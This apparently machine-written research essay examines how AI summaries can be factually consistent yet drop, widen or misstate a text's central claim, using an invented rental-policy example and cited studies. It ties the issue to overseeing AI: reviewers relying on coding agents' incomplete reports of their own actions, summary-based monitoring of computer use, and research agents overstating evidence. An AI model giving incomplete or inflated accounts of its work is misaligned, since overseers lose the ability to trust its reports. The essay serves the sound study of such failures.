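# Measuring whether machine summaries keep an argument's central claim

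## How a summary can be accurate and still miss the point

Automatic summarisation is the use of computer programs to shorten a long text while keeping its important content. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, now write such summaries fluently, but checking them is harder. Most checks look for statements that the source (the original text) does not support, such as a wrong date or an invented quotation. A summary can pass all these checks and still mislead readers about the source's main argument.

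This failure does the most damage with texts that argue for something, such as court opinions, scientific papers and editorials. It also matters for supervising AI. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for people to check directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) takes an older definition from Amodei and colleagues, the problem of using limited human oversight effectively. Supervisors read summaries because they cannot read everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a developer who hands a task to a coding agent and then reviews the message the agent wrote about its own work.

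### The parts of an argument

*Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) describes an argument as containing a claim, which is a statement open to dispute, and one or more premises, which are reasons for or against it. A long text usually has several claims, and the central claim is the one its author mainly argues for. *Generating Informative Conclusions for Argumentative Texts* (Syed, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2021) uses "main claim", "thesis" and "central claim" interchangeably, and notes that authors often leave this claim for the reader to infer. The rest of the argument depends on the central claim. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which compares essays by people and by language models, divides the rest into supporting claims, evidence, warrants (the links that make evidence count) and qualifications.

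A concession is a point that an author grants to the other side before asserting something that supports the opposite conclusion. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, give the example "This dress is gorgeous, but it is expensive". The first half suggests that the dress is worth buying, and the second half suggests that it isn't. A summary that repeats only that the dress is gorgeous quotes the speaker correctly but reverses the advice. They call a concession argumentative only when the second half expresses the speaker's own standpoint and its truth is not self-evident. "Although it is December, there is no snow" doesn't qualify, because it reports a surprising fact without arguing for anything.

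A claim's scope is the population, place, time and degree of certainty that its author limits it to. "This drug lowered blood pressure in men over sixty" has a narrower scope than "this drug lowers blood pressure", and evidence for the first may not support the second.

A short invented text, the rental passage, has all of these parts. Suppose that a columnist in a tourist city writes:

1. Short-term rentals push up rents in the old town.
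2. Residents there complain of noise.
3. Several cities have responded with bans.
4. The rent rise is confined to two districts.
5. A ban would cost other districts income.
6. The council should cap licences in the two districts and not ban rentals.

Sentence 6 is the central claim, and sentences 4 and 5 give reasons for it. Sentence 4 also narrows the complaint in sentence 1. In sentences 1 and 2, the columnist concedes that rentals do harm, which is what a supporter of a ban would say first. Sentence 3 is background, but it also helps the case for a ban because it shows that other places have taken the step the columnist opposes. A campaigner for a ban could therefore use half of the passage unchanged. This is not unusual, since an author who argues fairly against a popular position has to spend some time describing it.

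### Four summaries and what their readers would believe

Here are four summaries of the passage.

- **A.** The council should cap licences in two districts and not ban rentals, because the harm is local.
- **B.** Rentals push up rents and draw noise complaints in the old town, and several cities have banned them.
- **C.** The article discusses rentals and how cities respond.
- **D.** Cities should cap rentals and not ban them.

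One way to compare a summary with its source is to ask what a person would believe after reading only the summary, and then after reading the source. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *What's Left Unsaid?* to build a collection of 6,000 news previews, each a headline with an image. A language model described what a reader would understand from the preview alone and then from the full article, and judged whether the difference changed the apparent nature or implications of the event. In one example, the preview contains no false statement but suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article focuses on public worry that heavy-handed operations were hurting ordinary immigrants.

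For the rental passage a single question brings out the gap: what does the author want the council to do?

A reader of summary A answers correctly and can give a reason. The summary omits the lost income in sentence 5, and "the harm is local" slightly overstates sentence 4, because the columnist says the rise in rents is confined to two districts but doesn't say this about every harm. But the reader could act on A without being misled about the recommendation.

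A reader of B would probably answer that the author wants a ban, or at least leans towards one, because B describes two harms and then one remedy, a ban. People also expect a summary to include the author's conclusion, so they are likely to infer one from what is there when no other recommendation appears. This is a prediction about readers of an invented text, and a cautious reader might decline to answer. Still, no reader could work out the author's actual view from B, and the most natural guess is that the author supports a ban, which the author rejects.

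Readers of C can tell that they haven't learned the argument's central claim. Syed and colleagues draw on an old distinction between an indicative summary, which hints at the subject so that people can decide whether to read on, and an informative one, which covers the main content and can ideally replace the document. C is indicative, so it does little harm as a label in a search result but is useless to a supervisor who will never open the source.

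D keeps the direction of the columnist's recommendation but broadens its scope. The columnist recommended a cap to one council for two districts, and D omits those limits, extending the recommendation to all rentals in all cities. A mayor elsewhere, whose whole city has seen rents rise, would wrongly take the columnist to have recommended a cap there. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) describe the same process in summaries of science, where most of the ten models they tested broadened the findings even when the prompt demanded accuracy.

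### Why a consistency check passes summary B

A summary is factually consistent, or "faithful" as many researchers call it, if its source supports everything in it. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) compare methods for measuring factual consistency. They count a text as consistent if all its factual information agrees with its source, whether or not that information is true. Where annotators had judged a summary one sentence at a time, the researchers counted the whole summary as consistent only if every sentence was.

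Support usually means entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The rental passage entails that residents of the old town complain of noise, but not that cities in general should cap rentals.

B passes because sentences 1, 2 and 3 of the passage entail all of it. Improving the checker won't change this result, because the result is correct. The problem is the test itself. Under this test, a summary is consistent if the source entails every sentence in it. Deleting sentences from a consistent summary leaves only sentences that the source entails, so the shorter summary is also consistent, even if it no longer contains the central claim. Honovich and colleagues note in passing that a subset of a source text is not a paraphrase of it but may still be consistent with it.

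Suppose a model's summary has one sentence stating the author's recommendation and another giving the background to it, and a checker accepts both. If the model leaves out the recommendation, the checker still rates the summary "consistent", but the reader comes away with the opposite belief about the author's position. The checker would even rate an empty summary "consistent", because it contains no unsupported sentence.

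Many checkers report the share of supported sentences instead of a yes or no. If the source supports every sentence in a summary, deleting the central claim leaves the score at 100%. If the summary already contains an error, deleting a correctly stated central claim lowers the score, for example from 75% (three of four sentences) to 67% (two of three). But deleting any other supported sentence would lower it by the same amount, so the drop doesn't show that the central claim is missing. If the summary states the central claim badly, as D does, deleting it raises the score. Training or selecting models by such a score can therefore favor summaries that leave out the sentence that is hardest to state correctly, which in an argumentative text may well be the conclusion.

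Honovich and colleagues also exclude opinions from what they count as factual information. Sentence 6, the central claim of the rental passage, is an opinion about what a council ought to do, so if the definition is taken literally, neither the claim's absence from B nor its distortion in D would count. In practice, a checker that compares texts sentence by sentence will probably process D like any other sentence and may well reject it. D removes a qualifier from inside a sentence, which can make a supported statement unsupported, whereas B removes a whole sentence and leaves the others unchanged.

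The subset argument is somewhat idealised, however, because whole sentences can depend on one another. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied summaries made entirely of text copied from news articles. One article about Mount Everest reports that most climbers fail to reach the top, then that they leave their trash behind, and then, in a sentence beginning "That's why", that an army team will go up to collect it. A program kept only the first and third sentences, so the army now seems to be collecting trash because climbers fail. Pronouns and words like "there" cause similar problems. In sentence 2 of the rental passage, read alone, "there" has nothing to refer to. Deletion can therefore sometimes create an inconsistency that a good checker would find, but only where it disrupts the wording, and B's wording is intact. Zhang and colleagues have a separate category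 for the remaining cases, which are summaries that are grammatical and entailed by the source but mislead by what they select. Their annotators put about one summary in twenty in this category.

The definition of consistency could be broadened so that B fails if it leaves people thinking that the columnist favours a ban, since it then conveys something false. This is reasonable, and it is roughly why Zhang and colleagues speak of "broad" unfaithfulness. But the checker could then no longer just look for support for each sentence of the summary. It would have to work out what impression the sentences create together and compare that with the impression the whole source creates. Li and colleagues gave models this harder task, with the full article available. One with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) caught 42% of the misleading previews while clearing 95% of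 the harmless ones, and a related model about thirty times its size caught 76%.

Researchers who train summarisers have known about the general problem for some time. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model at OpenAI to summarise whole novels, using judgments from people who had not read the full books. They gave the accuracy of individual sentences as an example of a measure that is easy to take but "usually less aligned with our actual goals".

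### Two questions, two directions

An evaluator can test entailment in both directions, by asking whether the source supports the summary and whether the summary conveys the source's central claim.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. To test consistency, the evaluator uses the source as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis. To test whether the summary keeps the central claim, the evaluator uses the summary as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. B fails this second test because it does not entail that the council should cap licences in two districts and not ban rentals. Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, use the second direction to automate the older Pyramid method, in which assessors break human-written reference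 summaries into single facts and look for each fact in the machine's summary. They describe the resulting score as "essentially, a recall score", where recall is the share of the expected content that the summary includes.

| Summary | Does the source support it? | Does it convey the central claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, allowing for the looseness of "the harm is local" | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
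| C | Yes | No |
| D | No | In part: it opposes a ban but loses the council and the two districts |

The first question is not enough, as B shows, and neither is the second, because a lenient judge who looks only for "cap, don't ban" would pass D.

A "no" in the last column can mean that the summary omits the claim, as B does, or that it contradicts the claim, as "the council should ban rentals" would. Zhang and Bansal label both cases "not present". Elaraby and Litman's *ARC* (2025), a method for scoring summaries of legal opinions and scientific articles, separates missing facts from misrepresented ones, because a missing fact points to poor selection by the model and a misrepresented one to a mistake in what it wrote.

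Some evaluators already grade accuracy and completeness separately. At the AI company Anthropic, reviewers looking for misuse of a model that operates computers start with AI-written summaries of the traffic. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues report in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that staff compared such summaries with the original exchanges and found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The two scores can differ much more. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored six large language models on English texts. Faithfulness ranged from 84% to 89%, while completeness, the share of listed key facts that the summary conveyed, ranged from 37% to 55%.

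Completeness in that sense is close to coverage, the share of the source's important content that a summary contains. Low coverage is not a fault in itself. The coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied mentioned about one in eleven of their actions in their final reports, and few developers would want to read about every action. It matters which actions a report includes, and an average over many facts can hide that. If each sentence of the rental passage counts as one fact of equal weight, B covers three of the six (sentences 1, 2 and 3) and A covers two (sentence 6 and, loosely, sentence 4). B therefore scores higher, even though it points its reader towards a ban and A reports the author's recommendation.

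The original Pyramid method can correct the ranking by giving more weight to facts that appear in more of the reference summaries. Several people summarising the rental passage would presumably all include sentence 6. But many current datasets supply only one reference per text, in which case, as Zhang and Bansal note, every weight is 1. An evaluator with a single reference has to identify sentence 6 as the central claim some other way before scoring.

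## The errors to look for and how often they occur

A tester has to recognise six errors. A summary can omit the central claim, present a concession as the claim, widen the claim's scope, remove a hedge, drop an attribution or shift the emphasis. The errors overlap, and a single sentence can contain several.

The error in summary B is omission. In 2024, Gerben Wierda described an early case in which ChatGPT summarised a paper on pensions but left out its proposals. The models have changed since, so his example illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is now. Elaraby and Litman have counted omissions in summaries of legal opinions and scientific articles, and some authors complain about omissions in summaries of their own papers.

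A summary can also present a secondary finding as the main one. One abstract reported that "while exposure to disinformation had strong detrimental effects" on people's views about climate change, the researchers "found almost no evidence for protective effects of the inoculations", meaning the exercises that were supposed to prepare people against it. ChatGPT-4 wrote that the "main findings" were the harmful effects of disinformation. The abstract's "while" clause leads up to the main result, which ChatGPT-4's sentence omits. The clause is not a concession in Musi and colleagues' strict sense, since the harm done by disinformation is no argument against inoculation. Other sentences in the summary may have mentioned the inoculations, but a reader who had been told that the main findings were about something else would probably give those sentences little weight.

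One example of widened scope comes from a summary of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. In the trial, two weekly doses beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. The summary, by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, omitting the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

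Hedges are often only a word or two long. Another abstract reported that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o's summary turned this correlation into a causal claim that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

A summary that drops an attribution presents somebody's claim as a fact. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, call this "claim laundering", and their standard example is a contested statement that loses the words "police said". This can do more damage in an argumentative text, because a reader will credit an unattributed statement to the author, even if the author quoted it to reject it.

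Shifts of emphasis are the hardest errors to prove. A trial in patients with new hips or knees found that aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin did. In LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary, enoxaparin was more effective than aspirin at preventing clots. Both sentences rank the drugs in the same order, but the first reads as a warning about aspirin and the second as a point in favour of enoxaparin.

### How often models widen a scientific claim

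All these medical and climate examples come from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, for which Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Four were older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2). The other six, which they tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and some models also summarised 100 full medical articles.

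Two coders labelled each text's conclusions as "generalised" or "restricted". A text counted as generalised if any statement of its results did one of three things:

- described a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%", as in "parental warmth is protective" (linguists call such a statement a generic);
- used the present tense, where the past tense would have tied the result to the people studied;
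- recommended an action, where the source had only described a finding.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was high, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.79 and 0.95.

The study's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are net of the abstracts that already had generalised conclusions. The 73% comes from LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries of 100 medical abstracts under one of the prompts. Of the abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions, compared with 93 of the summaries of all 100. The range covers three prompts: a plain request, a request to take a deep breath and work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

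| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

*Additional summaries with generalised conclusions, per 100 medical abstracts.*

The other four models received only the plain request for these abstracts. LLaMA 2 70B scored 31, ChatGPT-4.5 scored 21, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 and Claude 2 scored −1, meaning that Claude 2 produced one fewer generalised summary than there were generalised abstracts.

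These numbers depend heavily on the medical abstracts. Across all 200 abstracts, 108 had generalised conclusions, so 88 of the 100 from the multidisciplinary journals must have had them before they were summarised. At least on this measure, a summariser can hardly widen a conclusion that is already broad. The high rates therefore describe how summarisers treat claims that careful authors have limited, which is the case a tester should care about most.

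ChatGPT-4o's errors also ran mostly in one direction. Given a plain request for a summary, it widened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3. If the model were only making random mistakes with tense and quantifiers, the two numbers should be closer. Claude 2 erred about equally in both directions, widening 10 conclusions out of 200 and narrowing 13.

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that received the instruction except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, the odds rose by a factor of 1.9. The result only just passed the study's threshold for significance, and the plausible values run from 1.1 to 3.3, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may backfire in the way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, though they did not test this. Another possible explanation is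 that the instruction never mentions scope. A model could avoid "inaccuracy", as the word is ordinarily understood, and still write "is effective" for "was effective in this trial". Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) did help, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with people on the 100 full articles, each of which had an expert summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing generalised conclusions, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. People often repeat this as "five times more likely", and the abstract uses nearly those words, but that overstates the difference. If a quarter of the expert summaries had generalised conclusions, an odds ratio of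 4.85 would mean that about 62% of the models' summaries did, which is about two and a half times the experts' rate.

The odds ratio of 4.85 also averages over systems with very different results. The study's coefficients give odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models. Its human summaries came from specialists writing for other specialists, and such writers are probably more careful than a university press office.

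### Whether a dropped qualifier is an error

One reasonable objection is that summaries are meant to leave things out, and whether a qualifier can be dropped depends on what the summary is for. Summary D would mislead the mayor of another city, but it is good enough for someone who only wants to know which side the columnist takes. Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree. They say that broad statements are essential to science and often useful to the public, and they did not check whether the evidence justified any particular generalisation. They judged summaries against the source's own wording, reasoning that a user who asks only for a summary has not asked for the findings to be extended.

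That defence works for dulaglutide but is weaker for some of the other cases they count. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind each day. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralisation because the tense changed from past to present, even though the model added a hedge.

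The coding of overgeneralisations depends mostly on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the four older models by type of change, and in every condition the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so a summary that introduces one into a past-tense conclusion also counts as a change of tense. The percentages are best read as the rate at which models stop tying a result to the study that produced it. That rate includes changes that would mislead nobody as well as changes that would mislead a doctor.

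How much such sentences mislead depends on how people read them, which a follow-up study examined. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with higher degrees. Each conclusion was written as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to act on it, all on five-point scales. The researchers also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

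Wording had a modest effect on how widely readers took a claim to apply. They rated generics as broader than past-tense versions by 0.36 of a point and broader than hedged versions by 0.30. Compared with laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly (by 0.32 and 0.48 of a point), while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as broader (by 0.25 and 0.53). A lay reader may therefore take a scientist's generic more broadly than the scientist meant it. The models also rated generics as much more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by a full point.

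Laypeople also rated the past-tense versions as much broader than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Peters and colleagues conclude that the past tense may protect lay readers less than people assume. This weakens the case for one of the 2025 study's remedies, making models summarise in the past tense. It also suggests that testers should probably treat a change of tense as less serious than a missing dose or population.

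When the researchers asked how best to report a finding, 64% of the people who chose a wording preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, with the explanation that hedging can dilute the message for non-experts. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly made the same choice as the people. It also justified some of its high ratings by citing other research on the same question, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that a broad reading can be right when the wider literature supports it. But evidence from other papers can support a claim without showing that the summarized paper makes it.

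Participants in the follow-up saw single sentences without the surrounding article, so their ratings may partly reflect how broad a sentence sounds, regardless of what they believed about the finding.

Because of this objection, the tester should decide before scoring which limits are part of the claim. In the rental passage, "the two districts" is part of it, because the columnist's whole argument depends on the harm being local.

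### How far the 2025 rates still hold

The percentages above are for models that their makers have since replaced. The closest measurement on 2026 models uses a different task, so it can show whether the tendency persists but can't update the percentages. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. It defines a claim as "smoothed" if the cited documents partly support it but the claim is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

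The method uses two AI agents to check each main conclusion in a report against the cited documents. One looks for support and the other for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A language model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more means it is materially misleading.

Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the claims from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more. The figures were 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One report, for example, said that a technique for training a shared model across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem that their data differ, but the evidence it cited showed that performance still got worse as the differences grew.

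These shares may be somewhat high. Two people scored 73 of the claims, and the first person agreed with only 62% of the model's flags for material smoothing. But the two people's scores differed from each other about as often as the model's differed from the first person's, so some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the judgment.

In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee advised people to use Claude for summarising science because its summaries stayed closest to the scope of the originals. In the newer study, the GPT models smoothed less than the Claude models did. The two studies used different tasks, but the 2025 ranking is no longer a good basis for choosing a summariser.

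Instructions also helped this time. Singha Roy and colleagues told Luna and Sonnet 5 to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, and gave them the full text of the documents they had cited. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone did much less. Part of the reason is that Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, so they couldn't report limitations that appeared in the rest.

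That explanation doesn't apply to the 2025 study, which gave every model the whole text. Together, the two studies suggest that models widen claims whether or not they have seen the limits on those claims. They also suggest that an instruction about the strength of claims works better than a general demand for accuracy, although no experiment has compared the two instructions on the same models.

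### Distortions in news summaries and in stories

Park and colleagues looked for a wider range of errors. They had three small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) rewrite about 2,000 news articles both as a summary and as a short story told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a neighbour or a historian. The two models that had not written a given version checked it for six types of distortion. For stories, they also judged whether each distortion was acceptable given the narrator's point of view.

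| Distortion | What happens | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim laundering | A contested claim loses its attribution | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective omission | Substantive content goes, beyond what the length requires | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented addition | Facts or evaluations appear that the source lacks | 41.7% | 54.6% |
| Causal fading | A stated cause becomes a mere sequence of events | 2.4% | 16.9% |
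| Vanishing actor | A harmful act loses the person who did it | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Role reversal | Perpetrator and victim change places | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Role reversal was the only error that occurred solely in stories. Vanishing actors and faded causes also occurred in summaries, but six or seven times less often than in stories. Someone testing summaries should therefore focus mainly on lost attributions, omissions and additions.

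The figures for those three are uncertain. The judges differed so much in strictness that the standard deviation for additions in summaries is 32 percentage points, on an average of 42. The columns also count changes differently. Every change that a judge detected in a summary counts against it, because a summary has no narrator to excuse the change. For stories, the researchers left out the excused changes, including more than half of the omissions. If they had counted them, stories would show more omission than summaries. The contrast for vanishing actors and faded causes is more reliable, because it held for every judge and leaving out the excused changes makes it smaller.

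One of their cases shows why a consistency check has trouble with such changes. An article reported that a man had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and then allegedly raped her. In the story, the two talk, and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". This doesn't contradict the article, but it no longer presents the assault as something the man allegedly did.

Park and colleagues checked 1,445 stories about crimes, disasters and similar events for contradictions and found none in 562 of them. In 34% of those 562, at least one judge found a vanished actor, a faded cause or a role reversal. The judges agreed on such an error in only 27 stories, about 5%. The true share of distorted stories among those that pass the contradiction check could lie between these figures, or outside them if the judges make the same mistakes.

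The three researchers then labelled 50 of the disputed cases themselves. Where the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion was present, the researchers reached moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.38). Where the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion was justified, the researchers' agreement was slightly worse than chance. As in the earlier objection about purpose, people can often agree on what a summary changed and still disagree on whether the change was justified.

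None of the six error types covers the loss of a central claim, since most news reports don't argue for one. The closest is selective omission, which the researchers define mainly by whether the summary keeps who did what to whom.

### Whether close wording protects the claim

Models stick to their source's words more than people do, but that doesn't necessarily make their summaries safer. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) built BiomedTLDR from annotated bibliographies, in which researchers add a sentence or so on why a cited paper matters. It pairs 35,626 of these notes with the abstracts of the papers they describe. Five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) summarised the same abstracts. In the researchers' notes, 46% of the words did not appear in the abstract, compared with between 33% and 40% in the models' summaries.

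The models did not seem to choose the wrong content as a result. Many papers had notes from several researchers, so Lyu and Ke could compare how closely a model's notes and a second researcher's notes each matched the first researcher's. The best models scored slightly higher than the second researcher on two of the five measures and lower on the other three. Lyu and Ke conclude that some models are as good as people at finding the important information. The evidence is mixed, partly because the measures disagree. DeepSeek-R1, which did best on one measure, also wrote 60 words on average where people wrote 25, and a longer text has more chances to match. The researchers may also have read the whole paper, which would give them words that the abstract lacks.

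These measures compare words and general similarity of meaning, but they don't test whether the summary states what the paper argues. No experiment described here measures both closeness of wording and loss of the central claim in the same summaries, so any link between the two has to be argued from cases. These cases suggest that copying can keep or lose the claim, depending on which sentences the model copies. In the dulaglutide summary, the model lost the limits by rewording, so copying would have saved the claim. But copying sentences 1, 2 and 3 of the rental passage word for word would produce a summary as misleading as B.

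Peer review is a related case, although a review is more than a summary. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had five models review 1,683 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, and compared these reviews with 6,495 written by people. The models described the papers' contributions and methods well. The researchers measured how much each section of a review contained by counting its scientific terms, such as the names of methods, tasks and materials.

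For good papers at one conference, GPT-4o's lists of strengths contained 16% more of these terms than human reviewers' lists, and its lists of weaknesses contained 59% fewer. The human reviewers' lists of weaknesses grew from 9.1 terms for good papers to 13.7 for weak ones, while GPT-4o's grew only from 3.7 to 3.9. A weak paper seldom discusses its own flaws, so a reviewer who stays close to its text will have little to say about them.

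## Deciding what the central claim is before scoring

A tester has to decide what a text's central claim is before judging whether a summary keeps it. The tester fixes a written statement of that claim, called the reference claim, before scoring any summaries, and then checks each summary against it.

### Why the claim has to come first

Without a key, people who rate summaries tend to fall back on general taste. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, collected ratings of twelve summarisers on 100 news articles. In one task, raters read the article and judged how well each summary covered its important content. In another, they rated the summaries without seeing the article. The systems' scores on the two tasks were closely correlated (0.93, where 1 is perfect), and raters favoured long summaries in both. Neither set of scores had much relation to ratings of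 how closely a summary matched a written reference. This suggests that people can have the source in front of them and still not judge by it. It doesn't prove that the references were good, and raters liked them less than the machine summaries.

A key also makes raters more consistent. Agreement on the article-based ratings was only 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. Agreement was 0.76 when raters only had to say whether a listed fact appeared in a summary.

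A tester who reads the summaries first may also write a key that resembles them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label themes in excerpts from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a language model. They scored GPT-4 by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. Experts picking out a central claim may be harder to sway than crowdworkers labelling themes, but testers can easily remove the risk by writing the key before they read the summaries.

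*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a procedure in which the annotator reads a court judgment and lists its legal issues, each as a clause beginning with "whether", before looking at the model's list. The annotator then matches the two lists by content.

### A record with five fields

A summary can get part of a claim right, so a key is more useful if it separates the parts. The table gives a record for the rental passage and marks summaries B, C and D against it.

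| Field | Reference claim | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition | The council should cap rental licences and not ban rentals | Missing | Missing | Kept |
| Stance | For a cap, against a ban | Missing, and a ban seems favoured | Missing | Kept |
| Scope | This council; a cap in the two districts | Missing | Missing | Wrong: all cities, all rentals |
| Strength | A firm recommendation, with no hedge | Missing | Missing | Kept |
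| Main reasons | The rent rise is confined to two districts; a ban would cost other districts income | Missing | Missing | Missing |

B and C leave out all five fields, while D gets only the scope wrong. D also omits the reasons, which is acceptable in a short one-sentence summary, so the tester should decide in advance which fields a summary of a given length must include.

The tester can have a model state the proposition, using a prompt from *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a collection of annotated texts on Swiss ballot initiatives. The prompt calls for one neutral sentence about what should change, worded so that people could vote for or against it, with no arguments or extra details.

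The stance needs its own field because a writer can identify a claim's subject but get the author's side wrong. Syed and colleagues define a conclusion as a statement that conveys a stance towards a target. Two professional writers checked conclusions that the researchers' models generated for forum posts. Of the failures by models trained for the task, 56% to 69% had the wrong target, about 23% had the wrong stance, and the rest made no argument.

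### Four ways to obtain the claim

One option is to use the author's own statement of the central claim. Authors know what they meant, and some have already written it down. Syed and colleagues collected 61,695 posts from ChangeMyView, a forum whose rules require each title to sum up the writer's view as a statement. But most texts have no such title, and busy authors may not answer a tester's questions. An author's statement also describes the argument they intended, which may differ from the one they wrote.

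**Trained readers can mark the central claim.** They can work on any text and judge what it conveys, but they are slow and expensive, they disagree, and they may need to know the field. In *Claim Extraction in Biomedical Publications using Deep Discourse Model and Transfer Learning* (2019), pairs of biomedical experts marking claims in abstracts reached a kappa of 0.58 to 0.68, while crowdworkers without that background reached 0.10. Training may partly make up for not knowing the field. In *Investigating the Role of Argumentation in the Rhetorical Analysis of Scientific Publications* (2018), Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues trained four people to annotate computer graphics papers, and the one computer scientist agreed with the others about as well as they agreed with one another.

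The tester can take the central claim from the abstract or the ruling, which requires little effort and uses the author's own words. But abstracts can overstate. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in science, checks statements from abstracts and introductions against the evidence. If a tester copies an exaggerated abstract into the answer key, a summary that reports the paper's real finding will lose marks. A summariser that has seen the abstract can also score well just by repeating it. A court's ruling is a safer source for the outcome, but "appeal dismissed" gives none of the reasoning.

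**A model extracts it.** This is the only way to cover thousands of texts without a lot of human work. Kim and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash extract the main argument of each essay in their collection. One of the researchers checked 30 extractions and found that all of them matched the essay. That is a good result on short opinion pieces, but approving a model's claim is easier than writing the same claim independently. When one of the researchers independently labelled the stance of 20 essays on a five-point scale, the label matched the model's 70% of the time. On legal arguments, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model correctly identified the type of the main argument only half the time. It did better on the type of the first argument.

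Agreement between two models is weak evidence that their answer is right. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's labels matched those of people working alone (0.47 and 0.44).

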